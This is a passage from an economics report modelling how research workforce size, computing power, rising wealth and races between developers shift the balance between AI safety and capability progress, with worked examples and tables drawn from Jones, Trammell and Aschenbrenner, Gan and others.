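With a constant workforce, the gain in safety knowledge before capabilities reach a fixed level is proportional to L^(λ_S − λ_K). This gain is the increase in S^(1−φ_S), which grows at a steady pace when the number of researchers is constant. Suppose λ is 0.5 in safety and 0.8 in capabilities, and both fields get 10 percent more researchers. Capabilities research speeds up by 7.9 percent, so the world reaches the capability level in 7.3 percent less time. Safety research speeds up by only 4.9 percent, so it makes about 2.8 percent less progress before that level is reached. Other pairs of values give the following results for the same 10 percent increase.

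| λ in safety | λ in capabilities | Time to the capability level | Pace of safety research | Safety progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.3% shorter | 4.9% faster | 2.8% less |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.3% shorter | 7.9% faster | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.7% shorter | 7.9% faster | 2.9% more |
| 0 | 0.8 | 7.3% shorter | unchanged | 7.3% less |

The bottom row describes safety progress that depends only on how much time passes. Extra researchers don't speed it up, so the loss is the full 7.3 percent. Some of what makes AI safer may work this way, such as courts and legislatures learning from accidents. If half of safety progress came from such processes and the other half from research with a λ of 0.8, the loss would be about 3.7 percent.

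But capabilities progress can also depend on calendar time. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, and a long training run takes months. If capabilities advanced on a fixed schedule and safety research had a λ of 0.5, 10 percent more researchers would produce 4.9 percent more safety progress without changing the arrival date.

Converting these figures into safety knowledge itself requires a value for φ. If safety researchers start with very little knowledge, a 2.8 percent loss in the measure above means about 5.6 percent less knowledge when φ_S is 0.5 and about 1.4 percent less when φ_S is −1.

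All of these effects are fairly small, even though a 10 percent larger research workforce is a big change for general economic growth to produce. A modest change in the safety share could cancel them. In the example with a 2.8 percent loss, raising the safety share of researchers from 5 to about 5.3 percent would make up for the loss.

The theory doesn't determine which λ is larger. Yudkowsky's picture of safety as a chain of insights implies a low λ_S. But much duplication comes from competition, and AI developers compete in secret over capabilities, whereas safety researchers more often publish their methods. Safety is also the smaller field, and 50 people can probably find separate problems more easily than 950 can. If crowding gets worse as a field grows, λ could be higher in safety for that reason alone.

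### Computing power as a second input

So far the only input has been people, but AI research also uses a great deal of computing power. Suppose the pace of each field depends on the number of researchers to the power λ and on the computing power M available for research to the power μ (mu), again with fixed shares for the two fields. The safety knowledge that people gain per unit of capability is then proportional to

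$$L^{\lambda_S-\lambda_K}\, M^{\mu_S-\mu_K}$$

so it matters which input grows. Suppose safety research has a λ of 0.5 and a μ of 0.1, and capabilities research has 0.4 for both. Ten percent more researchers would raise safety progress before a fixed capability level by about 1 percent. Ten percent more computing power would lower it by about 2.8 percent, and 10 percent more of both would lower it by about 1.9 percent. For the two effects to cancel, the number of researchers would have to grow three times as fast as computing power.

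Economic growth can therefore help or hurt safety even when the exponents and the safety share stay the same. In this example, growth helps if it mostly adds scientists and hurts if it mostly adds chips. If safety experiments come to depend on computing power as heavily as capabilities research does, the exponents on M become equal, and the effect of growth depends only on how the exponents on people compare.

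### A larger population and a faster-growing one

A one-off rise in population raises the hazard rate by a limited amount, unlike faster population growth, though the difference takes a long time to appear. In Aschenbrenner's model with the numbers used above, if the population jumps by 10 percent and then resumes growing by 1 percent a year, the output of consumption goods and safety goods immediately rises by 10 percent, which raises the hazard rate by about 1 percent. The extra scientists gradually lift both stocks of ideas to 21 percent above their old paths. Eventually, output of both kinds is 33 percent higher than it would have been and the hazard rate is 2.9 percent higher, but output and the hazard rate grow at their old rates. If population growth instead stays at 2 percent, the gap in the hazard rate keeps widening forever.

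The return to the old growth rate is remarkably slow. Jones, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a formula for how long growth takes to get halfway back to its long-run rate. In terms of λ and n it is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{g_0+g^*}{g_0}\right)$$

where g₀ is the growth rate of ideas just after the change and g* is the long-run rate. In the example, growth in ideas jumps from 2 to 2.2 percent a year and takes about 65 years to fall to 2.1 percent. After 20 years, the stocks of ideas are only 3.7 percent above their old paths, out of an eventual 21 percent.

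The same contrast appears when λ differs between the two fields. Suppose λ is 0.5 in safety and 0.8 in capabilities, and the number of AI researchers grows by 4 percent a year. The table compares a one-off 10 percent increase in researchers with a permanent rise in their growth rate to 5 percent. Each row is a capability level, labeled by how long it would take to reach without either change.

| Capability level | One-off 10% increase in researchers | Growth of 5% instead of 4% |
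|---|---|---|
| Reached after 20 years | 2.1% less safety progress | 2.5% less |
| Reached after 50 years | 1.3% less | 4.8% less |
| Reached after 100 years | 0.5% less | 6.7% less |
| Very distant | almost no change | 8.0% less |

After a one-off increase, the world reaches each capability level earlier, when its workforce has had less time to grow. The workforce at each level is therefore less than 10 percent larger than it would have been at that level without the increase, and at distant levels it is hardly larger. With permanently faster growth, the workforce at distant levels is about 32 percent larger, so the extra crowding in safety research persists. Over 20 years, though, the two changes have nearly the same effect.

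### Slowing and falling populations

Many countries now face the opposite situation. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that women in high-income countries were having about 1.7 children on average in the United Nations figures of 2019, when slightly more than two are needed to keep a population constant. He asks what happens to a growth model if the population shrinks at a steady rate η (eta) instead of growing. The stock of ideas then approaches a ceiling:

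$$\frac{A^*}{A_0} = \left(1 + \frac{(1-\phi)\,g_0}{\lambda\eta}\right)^{1/(1-\phi)}$$

where A₀ is today's stock and g₀ its current growth rate. The reason for the ceiling is easiest to see when λ is 1. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all the research that people will ever do adds up to 100 years of work by today's workforce. With productivity growth that starts at 1 percent and a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, Jones calculates that income per person would end up only 60 to 90 percent higher than it is now.

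With a constant population, growth also fades toward zero, but knowledge still rises without limit. The long-run difference between a slightly shrinking population and a constant one is therefore larger than the small difference in birth rates suggests.

If λ is again 0.5 in safety and 0.8 in capabilities, a shrinking workforce has the opposite effect to a growing one, and more safety progress is made by the time AI reaches a given capability level. Suppose a constant workforce would reach some level in 20 years. If the number of researchers instead falls by 1 percent a year in both fields, that level is reached about 1.8 years later, with about 3.2 percent more safety progress. Capability levels that would take today's workforce more than 125 years are never reached. Total safety progress is also limited, to what today's workforce would make in 200 years.

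A slowdown can be much worse under the hazard rate in Aschenbrenner's model. When ε − β was −0.1 and the population grew by 1 percent a year, the chance of long-run survival was about 72 percent. If the population stops growing, safety still improves relative to danger, but so slowly that the total hazard is no longer finite, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. When ε is larger than β, a shrinking population eventually lowers the hazard rate because fewer people produce fewer dangerous goods, but humanity would then be avoiding catastrophe by dwindling away.

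None of this matters much for the next decade or two, when the number of AI researchers can grow quickly even if the population shrinks. The total number of researchers may also keep growing for some time. In a 2014 paper with John Fernald, summarized in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones expected the rise of China, India and other emerging economies to make the world's research workforce grow rapidly for at least several decades.

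A larger population is also not necessarily a richer one. Eden and Kuruc (2023) combine Jones's theory, in which more people produce more ideas, with the limits on natural resources that more people have to share. They describe the overall effect of population on living standards as considerably uncertain. This uncertainty matters little if the safety share is fixed, because a larger population then affects the balance between safety and capabilities mainly through the number of researchers. It would matter more if the safety share depended on income per person.

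Jones does not offer his shrinking world as a forecast, and he names AI as one thing that could prevent it by producing ideas in place of the missing people. If AI systems do a large part of the research, L has to include them, and it can grow as fast as developers add computing power. λ would then describe how much a field gains from running many copies of the same system at once. Copies that tend to try the same approach would duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do, and safety would lose ground to capabilities if this duplication were greater in safety research.

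## Growth models in which richer societies buy more safety

People may spend a larger fraction of their income on safety as they get richer, which models with a fixed safety share leave out. Economists have built several models in which people do this, and in most of them faster growth makes a catastrophe less likely over the whole future. The result is strongest when danger builds up with time and governments respond to rising wealth as they should, but both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

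### Why richer people pay more for safety

Economists often describe how much people gain from consumption with the formula

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here C is consumption per person, scaled so that life is barely worth living at C = 1, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1.5, someone whose consumption doubles gains only 35 percent as much from another dollar as before. Giving up 1 percent of their consumption now means giving up twice as many dollars, but it hurts only 71 percent as much. Their life is also better, so they have more to lose.

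Both effects raise the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set this ratio at about 4 today. With a γ of 1.5, it rises to about 6.5 when consumption doubles and keeps rising without limit. If γ were 0.5, the ratio could never exceed 2, however rich people became. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics and treat values of γ up to 2 as standard.

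In his 2019 paper, Aschenbrenner let a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone, divide workers and scientists between consumption and safety. While society is poor, the planner puts few into safety and the hazard rate rises. As society gets richer, the planner moves a growing share of both into safety, and the hazard rate can fall even where fixed shares would make it rise forever. In the earlier example with fixed shares, consumption and safety goods both grew by 3 percent a year and the hazard rate rose by 0.3 percent. If consumption grows by only 1 percent because people have moved into safety, and safety goods still grow by 3 percent, the hazard rate falls by 1.9 percent a year (with an ε of 1.1 and a β of 1). But if the hazard rate responds much more strongly to consumption than to safety goods, a catastrophe may be unavoidable in the long run whatever the planner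 does.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy judged that the predicted shift of priorities from growth to safety seems consistent with the data. He also explained how faster growth could be good even if it temporarily raises the danger. A society that isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety faces some risk each year of destroying itself, so it should want to get through that period quickly.

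Much of the safety people buy, such as better cars and hospitals, protects the buyer. Protection from a global catastrophe helps everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it, as the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Rich people's purchases of safer cars are therefore only weak evidence that rich countries will pay for AI safety.

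### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper begins with a simpler model that has no policy at all. Technology A only ever advances, and the hazard rate δ(A) depends on its current level. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the total hazard over all future time. They add up this hazard by level of technology instead of by date:

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

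The dot again marks a rate of change, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world takes to make one unit of progress at that level. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. If the world moves through a range of technology twice as fast, that range's contribution halves and the other contributions stay the same.

In this model, the higher the risk peaks during a dangerous period, the stronger the reason to speed through it. A commenter in the thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the case for speed probably fails if the peak is high enough. This objection makes sense if hurrying itself raises the peak, but that would be transition risk, which the model leaves out.

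If the total hazard X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration in growth can't prevent it. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, by making X finite. A permanent halt to growth always leads to catastrophe eventually, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

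This calculation gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall as technology advances. If it doesn't fall, faster progress only brings the catastrophe sooner.

### The rise and fall of the hazard rate

The wealth effect provides a possible reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. A is now the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of it that they do consume, so C = Ax. They give up the rest by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The hazard rate becomes

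$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

A 1 percent increase in technology raises the hazard rate by α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by β percent. (In Aschenbrenner's 2019 paper, β measured the effect of safety goods.) The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all its growth into safety.

At first the planner sets x to 1 and lets the hazard rate rise, because consumption is scarce and the future is worth relatively little. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts to cut x, and from then on keeps to the rule

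$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v$$

where v is the value of civilization's future. The left side is the cost of giving up a small percentage of consumption, and the right side is the benefit from the lower risk. If γ is above 1, the cost shrinks as consumption grows, while v rises toward a ceiling. The two sides can stay equal only if the hazard rate δ falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that the economist Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

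| γ | Value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Levels off as people get richer | Settles at a constant above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Rises slowly without limit | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Rises faster without limit | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate approaches zero, but so slowly that the total hazard over time is still infinite. If γ is below 1, faster growth can make the catastrophe happen sooner. A poor, stagnant society might have a tiny hazard rate and last a very long time, while a growing one soon reaches the higher constant rate in the table.

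The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses a γ of 1.5, an α of 1 and a β of 2, with growth and the discount rate both set at 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of survival from today onward is about 65 percent.

The hazard rate declines very slowly after the peak. With these numbers, consumption eventually grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the total hazard in the simulation therefore comes after the peak.

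A sudden ten-year leap forward today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would remove ten years of risk at roughly today's hazard rate, or about 0.011 of the total hazard of 0.43. Lowering the hazard rate by 2.6 percent at every future date would have the same effect. A permanent doubling of the growth rate would halve the total hazard and raise the chance of survival to about 81 percent, even before the planner responds to the better prospects.

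Slow growth can make survival impossible. If technology grows like a power of time, tᵏ, survival in this model requires

$$k > \frac{\beta+\gamma-1}{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}$$

which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. This connects the result to population, because in the standard idea production function a constant number of researchers makes technology grow like t to the power 1/(1 − φ). If consumption grows in proportion to technology, a society with a constant research workforce would have no chance of surviving forever unless φ were above 0.8. Jones's estimate for the US economy is about −2.

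These results concern risk over the whole future. A ten-year leap barely changes safety at a given capability level, because the planner chooses x based on the level of technology and the value of the future after that point. A world that reaches some level early therefore takes the same precautions there as it would have taken later, and gains only by spending less time at lower levels. By contrast, an acceleration that people expect to continue makes the future more valuable, so the planner accepts less risk at each level of technology while the acceleration lasts.

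The model also uses the same variable, A, for both wealth and danger, but with AI the two can grow at different rates. If AI capabilities advance mostly independently of the rest of the economy, growth there makes people richer by the time AI reaches a given level, and they may then buy more protection. If growth mostly speeds up AI, people face dangerous systems while they are still relatively poor.

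### When the danger comes from the step itself

To study transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}\dot{A}^{\zeta}x^{\beta}$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when progress is 1 percent faster. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard rate but halves the time needed to develop a given set of technologies, so the total risk from developing them stays the same. Jones's 2016 and 2024 models of risky technology have this property. In the 2016 model, each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette, and its danger doesn't depend on how soon it follows the last one.

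If ζ is above 1, running ten risky experiments in one year is more dangerous than spreading them over a decade. This seems likely for AI, because developers who train models in close succession have less time to learn from each one before starting the next.

A planner who responds to the greater danger by cutting x weakens the effect of moving faster. The table shows how the risk from a short stretch of technology changes when the world crosses it twice as fast, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5.

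| ζ | No policy response | Optimal policy, with consumption cuts already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% less risk | 46% less |
| 1 | Unchanged | 43% less |
| 1.5 | 41% more | 38% less |

Without policy, faster progress raises the risk whenever ζ is above 1. With policy, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in this example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that ζ stays below this threshold under fairly standard assumptions, so a brief acceleration lowers the risk.

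The higher threshold applies only after the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, which makes this result much less reassuring than it looks. Until then, the threshold is still 1, and in the paper's simulation the planner doesn't begin for another 25 years.

The formula also assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way, so guarding against ten simultaneous experiments costs no more than guarding against one. The paper acknowledges that this is reasonable for some protection, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must have. AI safety includes both kinds. A good method for detecting deception might work on many models, but people still have to test each model and study its failures.

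If all the risk is transition risk, a permanent halt is the safest choice, because nobody takes the later steps. Taking the same steps more slowly is no safer, unless ζ is high enough for speed to add to the danger.

### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusions have become more qualified. In 2024 they called the conflict between growth and survival "typically illusory". In a new version from December 2025, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but beyond it growth and survival conflict. Leigh reads a draft dated 5 January 2026 as showing that faster growth can raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects protection.

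2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, quotes a passage from the new version that explains why the safest rate can be finite. Faster growth reduces state risk, but it increases transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The safest rate balances the two. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, because a complete halt would leave people exposed to that risk forever.

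Even if the safest speed is positive and finite, it could be slower or faster than today's. Suppose that at today's speed each step in technology takes a year, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and a transition risk of 0.4 percent per step, and that ζ is 2. The total risk is 0.5 percent per step. At half speed, the state risk per step doubles to 0.2 percent and the transition risk halves to 0.2 percent, for a total of 0.4 percent, which is the lowest possible. If we swap the two starting figures, the safest speed is twice today's. Much of the danger from AI probably comes from training and releasing systems that nobody yet understands, so the first case seems at least as plausible as the second.

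### Protection that follows the calendar

The most important exception in the 2024 paper is the earlier example in which protection improves only as time passes. In that example, raising k, the exponent on the growth of technology, from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the chance of survival from about 14 to 8 percent, and raising it to 1.5 eliminates that chance.

In this model, acceleration also makes the world less safe at a given level of capability. Technology reaches ten times its starting level after 99 years if k is 0.5, and in under four years if k is 1.5. By then, the safety factor that multiplies the danger has fallen to 0.0001 in the slower case but only to about 0.046 in the faster one, so the faster world is more than 400 times as dangerous at the same level of technology.

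Real protection comes partly from research, which money and better tools can speed up, and partly from slower processes such as lawmaking and treaty negotiations. The more AI safety depends on these slower processes, the closer the world is to this example and the weaker the case for acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results favoring acceleration depend on the assumption that policy tracks the level of technology perfectly, with no delay.

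### How much safety is worth buying

Jones has asked how much growth or income people should be willing to give up to lower the risk of catastrophe. In his Russian roulette model, a planner with a γ above 1 eventually stops technological progress because further consumption is no longer worth the danger. According to *AI acceleration* in Faster, please!, his 2024 paper on AI concludes that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer.

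This follows from the utility formula. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption can add only a limited amount of utility. Someone who values a year of life at four times a year's consumption should accept at most a one-in-three chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption if γ is 1.5, and at most one in nine if γ is 3. (These figures are calculated from the formula and are not in Jones's paper.) If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and enough consumption could justify almost any risk.

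In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from what people already pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, removing a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth roughly $100,000 to that person. How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

According to Leigh's lecture, some of Jones's calibrations justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones's baseline calibration, which also counts only people alive today, justifies more than 8 percent. For comparison, Jones notes that limiting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic cost around 4 percent of GDP.

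In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare AI scenarios ranging from explosive growth to human extinction. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety, and that under some assumptions people would prefer not to develop such AI.

These results don't fit well with the simulation of the Kuznets curve, in which the best amount to spend on safety today is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and attribute it to the shape of their hazard function, in which the first dollar of protection has only a modest effect. If that effect were very large, the planner would start spending at once, although the long-run path would be the same. This matters for AI because the decision about safety spending has to be made now, and the simulation is not a good reason to wait.

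Actual spending is far lower than Jones's figures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, though they think this leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulation. If the gap is roughly this large, governments could increase safety spending many times over without first getting richer.

### Where real policy may fall short

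The philosopher David Thorstad raised an early objection to the link between wealth and safety. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's danger is temporary. But he thinks the most worrying risks come from the growth of technology, while Aschenbrenner's first model assumed that risk comes from consumption. People would still know how to build a dangerous system if they consumed less.

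The 2024 model partly addresses this, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly and the Kuznets curve still appears. However, its formula lets the planner push the hazard rate as close to zero as desired by giving up enough consumption, no matter how advanced technology is. That is a strong assumption for AI, since anyone with a copy of an AI model might run it in secret. If policy could not remove a hazard of even 0.01 percent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be at most 37 percent, and no growth rate would allow survival forever.

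Shulman objected to the 2019 draft for a different reason. He argued in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered, and that high consumption doesn't remove this fear. He and Elliott Thornley also argued in a 2024 paper that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal even if they care little about the distant future.

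How much this weakens the case for growth depends on the kind of failure. Suppose governments follow the planner's rule but count only a tenth of the value of the future. A rough calculation with the simulation's numbers suggests that they would begin to act about 75 years later and the chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to a little over 10 percent. Growth would still lower the risk, because governments would still take more precautions as they got richer.

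If Shulman is right that rivalry prevents any cut in x, growth no longer helps. The hazard rate keeps rising with technology, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. From today's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe reaches one half after about 135 years if technology grows by 2 percent a year, and after about 84 years if it grows by 4 percent. Competition between AI developers might cause the same problem, because a company that fears losing its lead can have the same reason to cut corners at any level of income.

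### Centuries in the models, years in the forecasts

In the same discussion, a commenter called riceissa asked why the graphs in Aschenbrenner's paper span hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk look 20 to 100 years ahead. The question matters even more now that very capable systems exist. At 2 percent growth, people become 22 percent richer in ten years, and with the numbers used above, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption rises by about 16 percent. This increases the demand for safety, but AI capabilities can change drastically in a decade.

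AI might speed up economic growth enough to strengthen the wealth effect, but perhaps not soon. In a 2026 article (presented in Chinese by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*), Jones argues that tasks AI can't yet do will hold back growth, just as the weakest link limits a chain. If AI takes over nearly all of these tasks, growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year, but this may take decades. (Jones finished the article before becoming a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026.) If he is right, AI could become very dangerous well before it makes most people much richer.

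Models of a shorter period therefore leave out the wealth effect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers while AI advances rapidly. Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or capabilities research, and rising incomes play no part.

Even over a few years, the wealth effect is large enough to matter beside the crowding effects in the models with a fixed safety share. If consumption per person were 10 percent higher, a year of life would be worth about 7 percent more relative to a year's consumption. If the safety share of researchers rose in the same proportion, it would go from 5 to about 5.4 percent, slightly more than the rise needed to offset the crowding in the earlier example with 10 percent more researchers. A population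 that is 10 percent larger but no richer per person would bring the crowding without the offsetting rise in the safety share.

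## Models of competing developers

The planner in those growth models weighs all the benefits and harms of progress, but a company or state in a race bears only part of the harm it risks. Growth that would make a planner more careful could therefore leave competing developers as reckless as before, or make them more so.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far apart the two can be. In this model, one of N competing labs accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

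$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Under a rule that slows every lab equally, the threshold is only r, because no lab falls behind and the danger from every lab drops at once. A lab that slows down alone removes only the danger from its own systems and also falls behind its rivals.

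With three labs, the threshold is 0.25 percent a month under the common rule and 8.3 percent in a race. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the racing threshold. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent from a published scenario and fitted the strength of the contest to them, so they are inputs, and only the contrast with the common rule is a result.

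### When extra resources make AI safer

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams try to build the first AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More information about the other teams also raises it. However, the teams in the model have no budget that economic growth could increase.

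*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing its own split while the others keep theirs.

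If each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner on average. The effect on the risk at arrival, which is close to this report's measure of safety at a given capability level, depends on the number of firms. Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer firms than a critical number, because firms then expect to gain from the arrival of AGI, and raise it when there are more, because they then expect to lose.

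According to Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms would race toward something they expect to make them worse off because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result for firms that choose when to invest, and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

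### A worked example

A much simpler model, made up here for illustration, has the same pattern. Suppose n identical firms each put a fraction x of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a rate R of 20 percent a year, and one that spends a fraction x reaches it at the rate Rx. The probability that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe is the winner's x. If the AGI is safe, the winner gets a prize V and the others get nothing, but if there is a catastrophe, every firm loses L. Firms discount the future at a rate r of 5 percent a year.

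The risk here depends only on how the winner splits its resources. This matches the tie in the opening example, so resources can affect the risk only by changing what firms choose. In equilibrium,

$$V - 2x(V+L) = U \qquad\text{where}\qquad U = \frac{Rx\,[(1-x)V - nxL]}{r + nRx}$$

The left side is a firm's marginal gain from speed. U is the value to the firm of letting the race continue, which it gives up if it wins now. When U is positive, extra resources increase it, because AGI comes sooner and the firm discounts its expected gain less. The firm then gives up more by ending the race with a careless win, so it shifts toward safety. When U is negative, extra resources make it more negative, because the expected loss comes sooner. Winning now then looks better by comparison, so the firm shifts toward speed.

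U is zero when the number of firms, n, equals 2 + V/L, where V is the prize and L is the loss from a catastrophe. If V equals L, this critical number is three.

| Firms | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives, as a fraction of the prize | Risk on arrival | Risk if every firm has twice the resources | Expected wait, before and after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 11.2 and 5.8 years |
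| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.7 and 3.3 years |
| 5 | −0.13 | 27.8% | 28.2% | 3.6 and 1.8 years |

Doubling every firm's resources roughly halves the wait but changes the risk by less than one percentage point in either direction. These sizes come from the example's assumptions and are weak evidence about the real world. But they show that the change of sign, the surprising part of the result, may make little difference to the risk.

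### More firms

A bigger economy may also bring in new competitors, since more investors can afford to back a developer, though it may not if the cost of building the most advanced systems rises just as fast. In the example, a new competitor changes the risk more than bigger budgets do. If two firms double their resources, the risk falls from 22.4 to 21.6 percent, but if the same growth brings in a third firm, the risk rises to 25 percent.

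Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry raises the risk on arrival even when new firms bring no new resources, because dividing a fixed pool among more firms shifts it toward speed. In the example, splitting three firms' resources among five raises the risk from 25 to 27.5 percent. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

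*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about entry a year earlier. In its model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their systems. Looser restrictions make a system more competitive, but a catastrophe happens if the least restricted system crosses an unknown threshold. Two developers are the worst case, provided the prize is worth no more than the harm from a catastrophe, and further entry makes all developers more careful.

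The table compares this result with the others. The Polborn column uses the paper's formula and assumes that the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and that small advantages usually decide the contest. Only the direction of change is comparable across columns.

| Developers | Worked example | Gan | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 39% |
| 5 | 28% | 81% | 32% |

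The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the catastrophe. In the worked example, a firm's shortcuts do harm only if that firm wins. Each firm is less likely to win as rivals enter, so it has less reason to avoid shortcuts. In Polborn's model, all the systems come into use, and a developer that goes further than the rest is certain to raise the danger, however many rivals it has. The reward for going further shrinks as rivals enter, because a slight edge is less likely to beat them all.

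Both descriptions fit part of the AI industry. A race to build one decisive system resembles the worked example, while several companies selling similar models are closer to Polborn's case. Even in Polborn's case, another developer's entry is safe only if its system adds no danger. Gan also considers a version in which every new lab adds a fixed hazard. In that version, labs may put less into capabilities research as their number grows, but total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five in every case Gan calculates.

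### A bigger prize

Growth also makes leadership in AI worth more, because it brings more customers with more to spend. In the worked example with three firms, doubling this prize while the loss stays the same raises the risk from 25 to 31.5 percent. It also raises the critical number of firms from three to four, so further growth in each firm's resources would now lower the risk slightly. In Polborn's model with two developers, doubling the prize raises the risk from 42 to 58 percent. In Gan's model, labs also have other business value at stake, and when the prize goes from one to three times that value, the risk rises from 49 to 75 percent.

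But a richer economy also gives firms more to lose. If the prize and the loss both double, the risk stays the same in all three models, because it depends only on their ratio. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster ends all profits. Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from developing further against the risk of disaster, so doubling every profit doesn't change the point at which it stops.

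It matters whether growth raises the value of winning faster than the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. A general rise in incomes probably raises both, while a boom concentrated in AI could raise the value of winning much more. Growth would also favor safety if the people who run these firms became less willing to gamble as they got richer, but the models leave this out because they treat an extra dollar as equally valuable at every level of wealth.

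The three channels can easily push risk in opposite directions. If growth doubles the resources of two firms in the worked example, but also brings in a third firm and doubles the prize without changing the loss, the risk is 31.2 percent. With the extra resources alone, it would have fallen slightly.

### When rivals can slow down together

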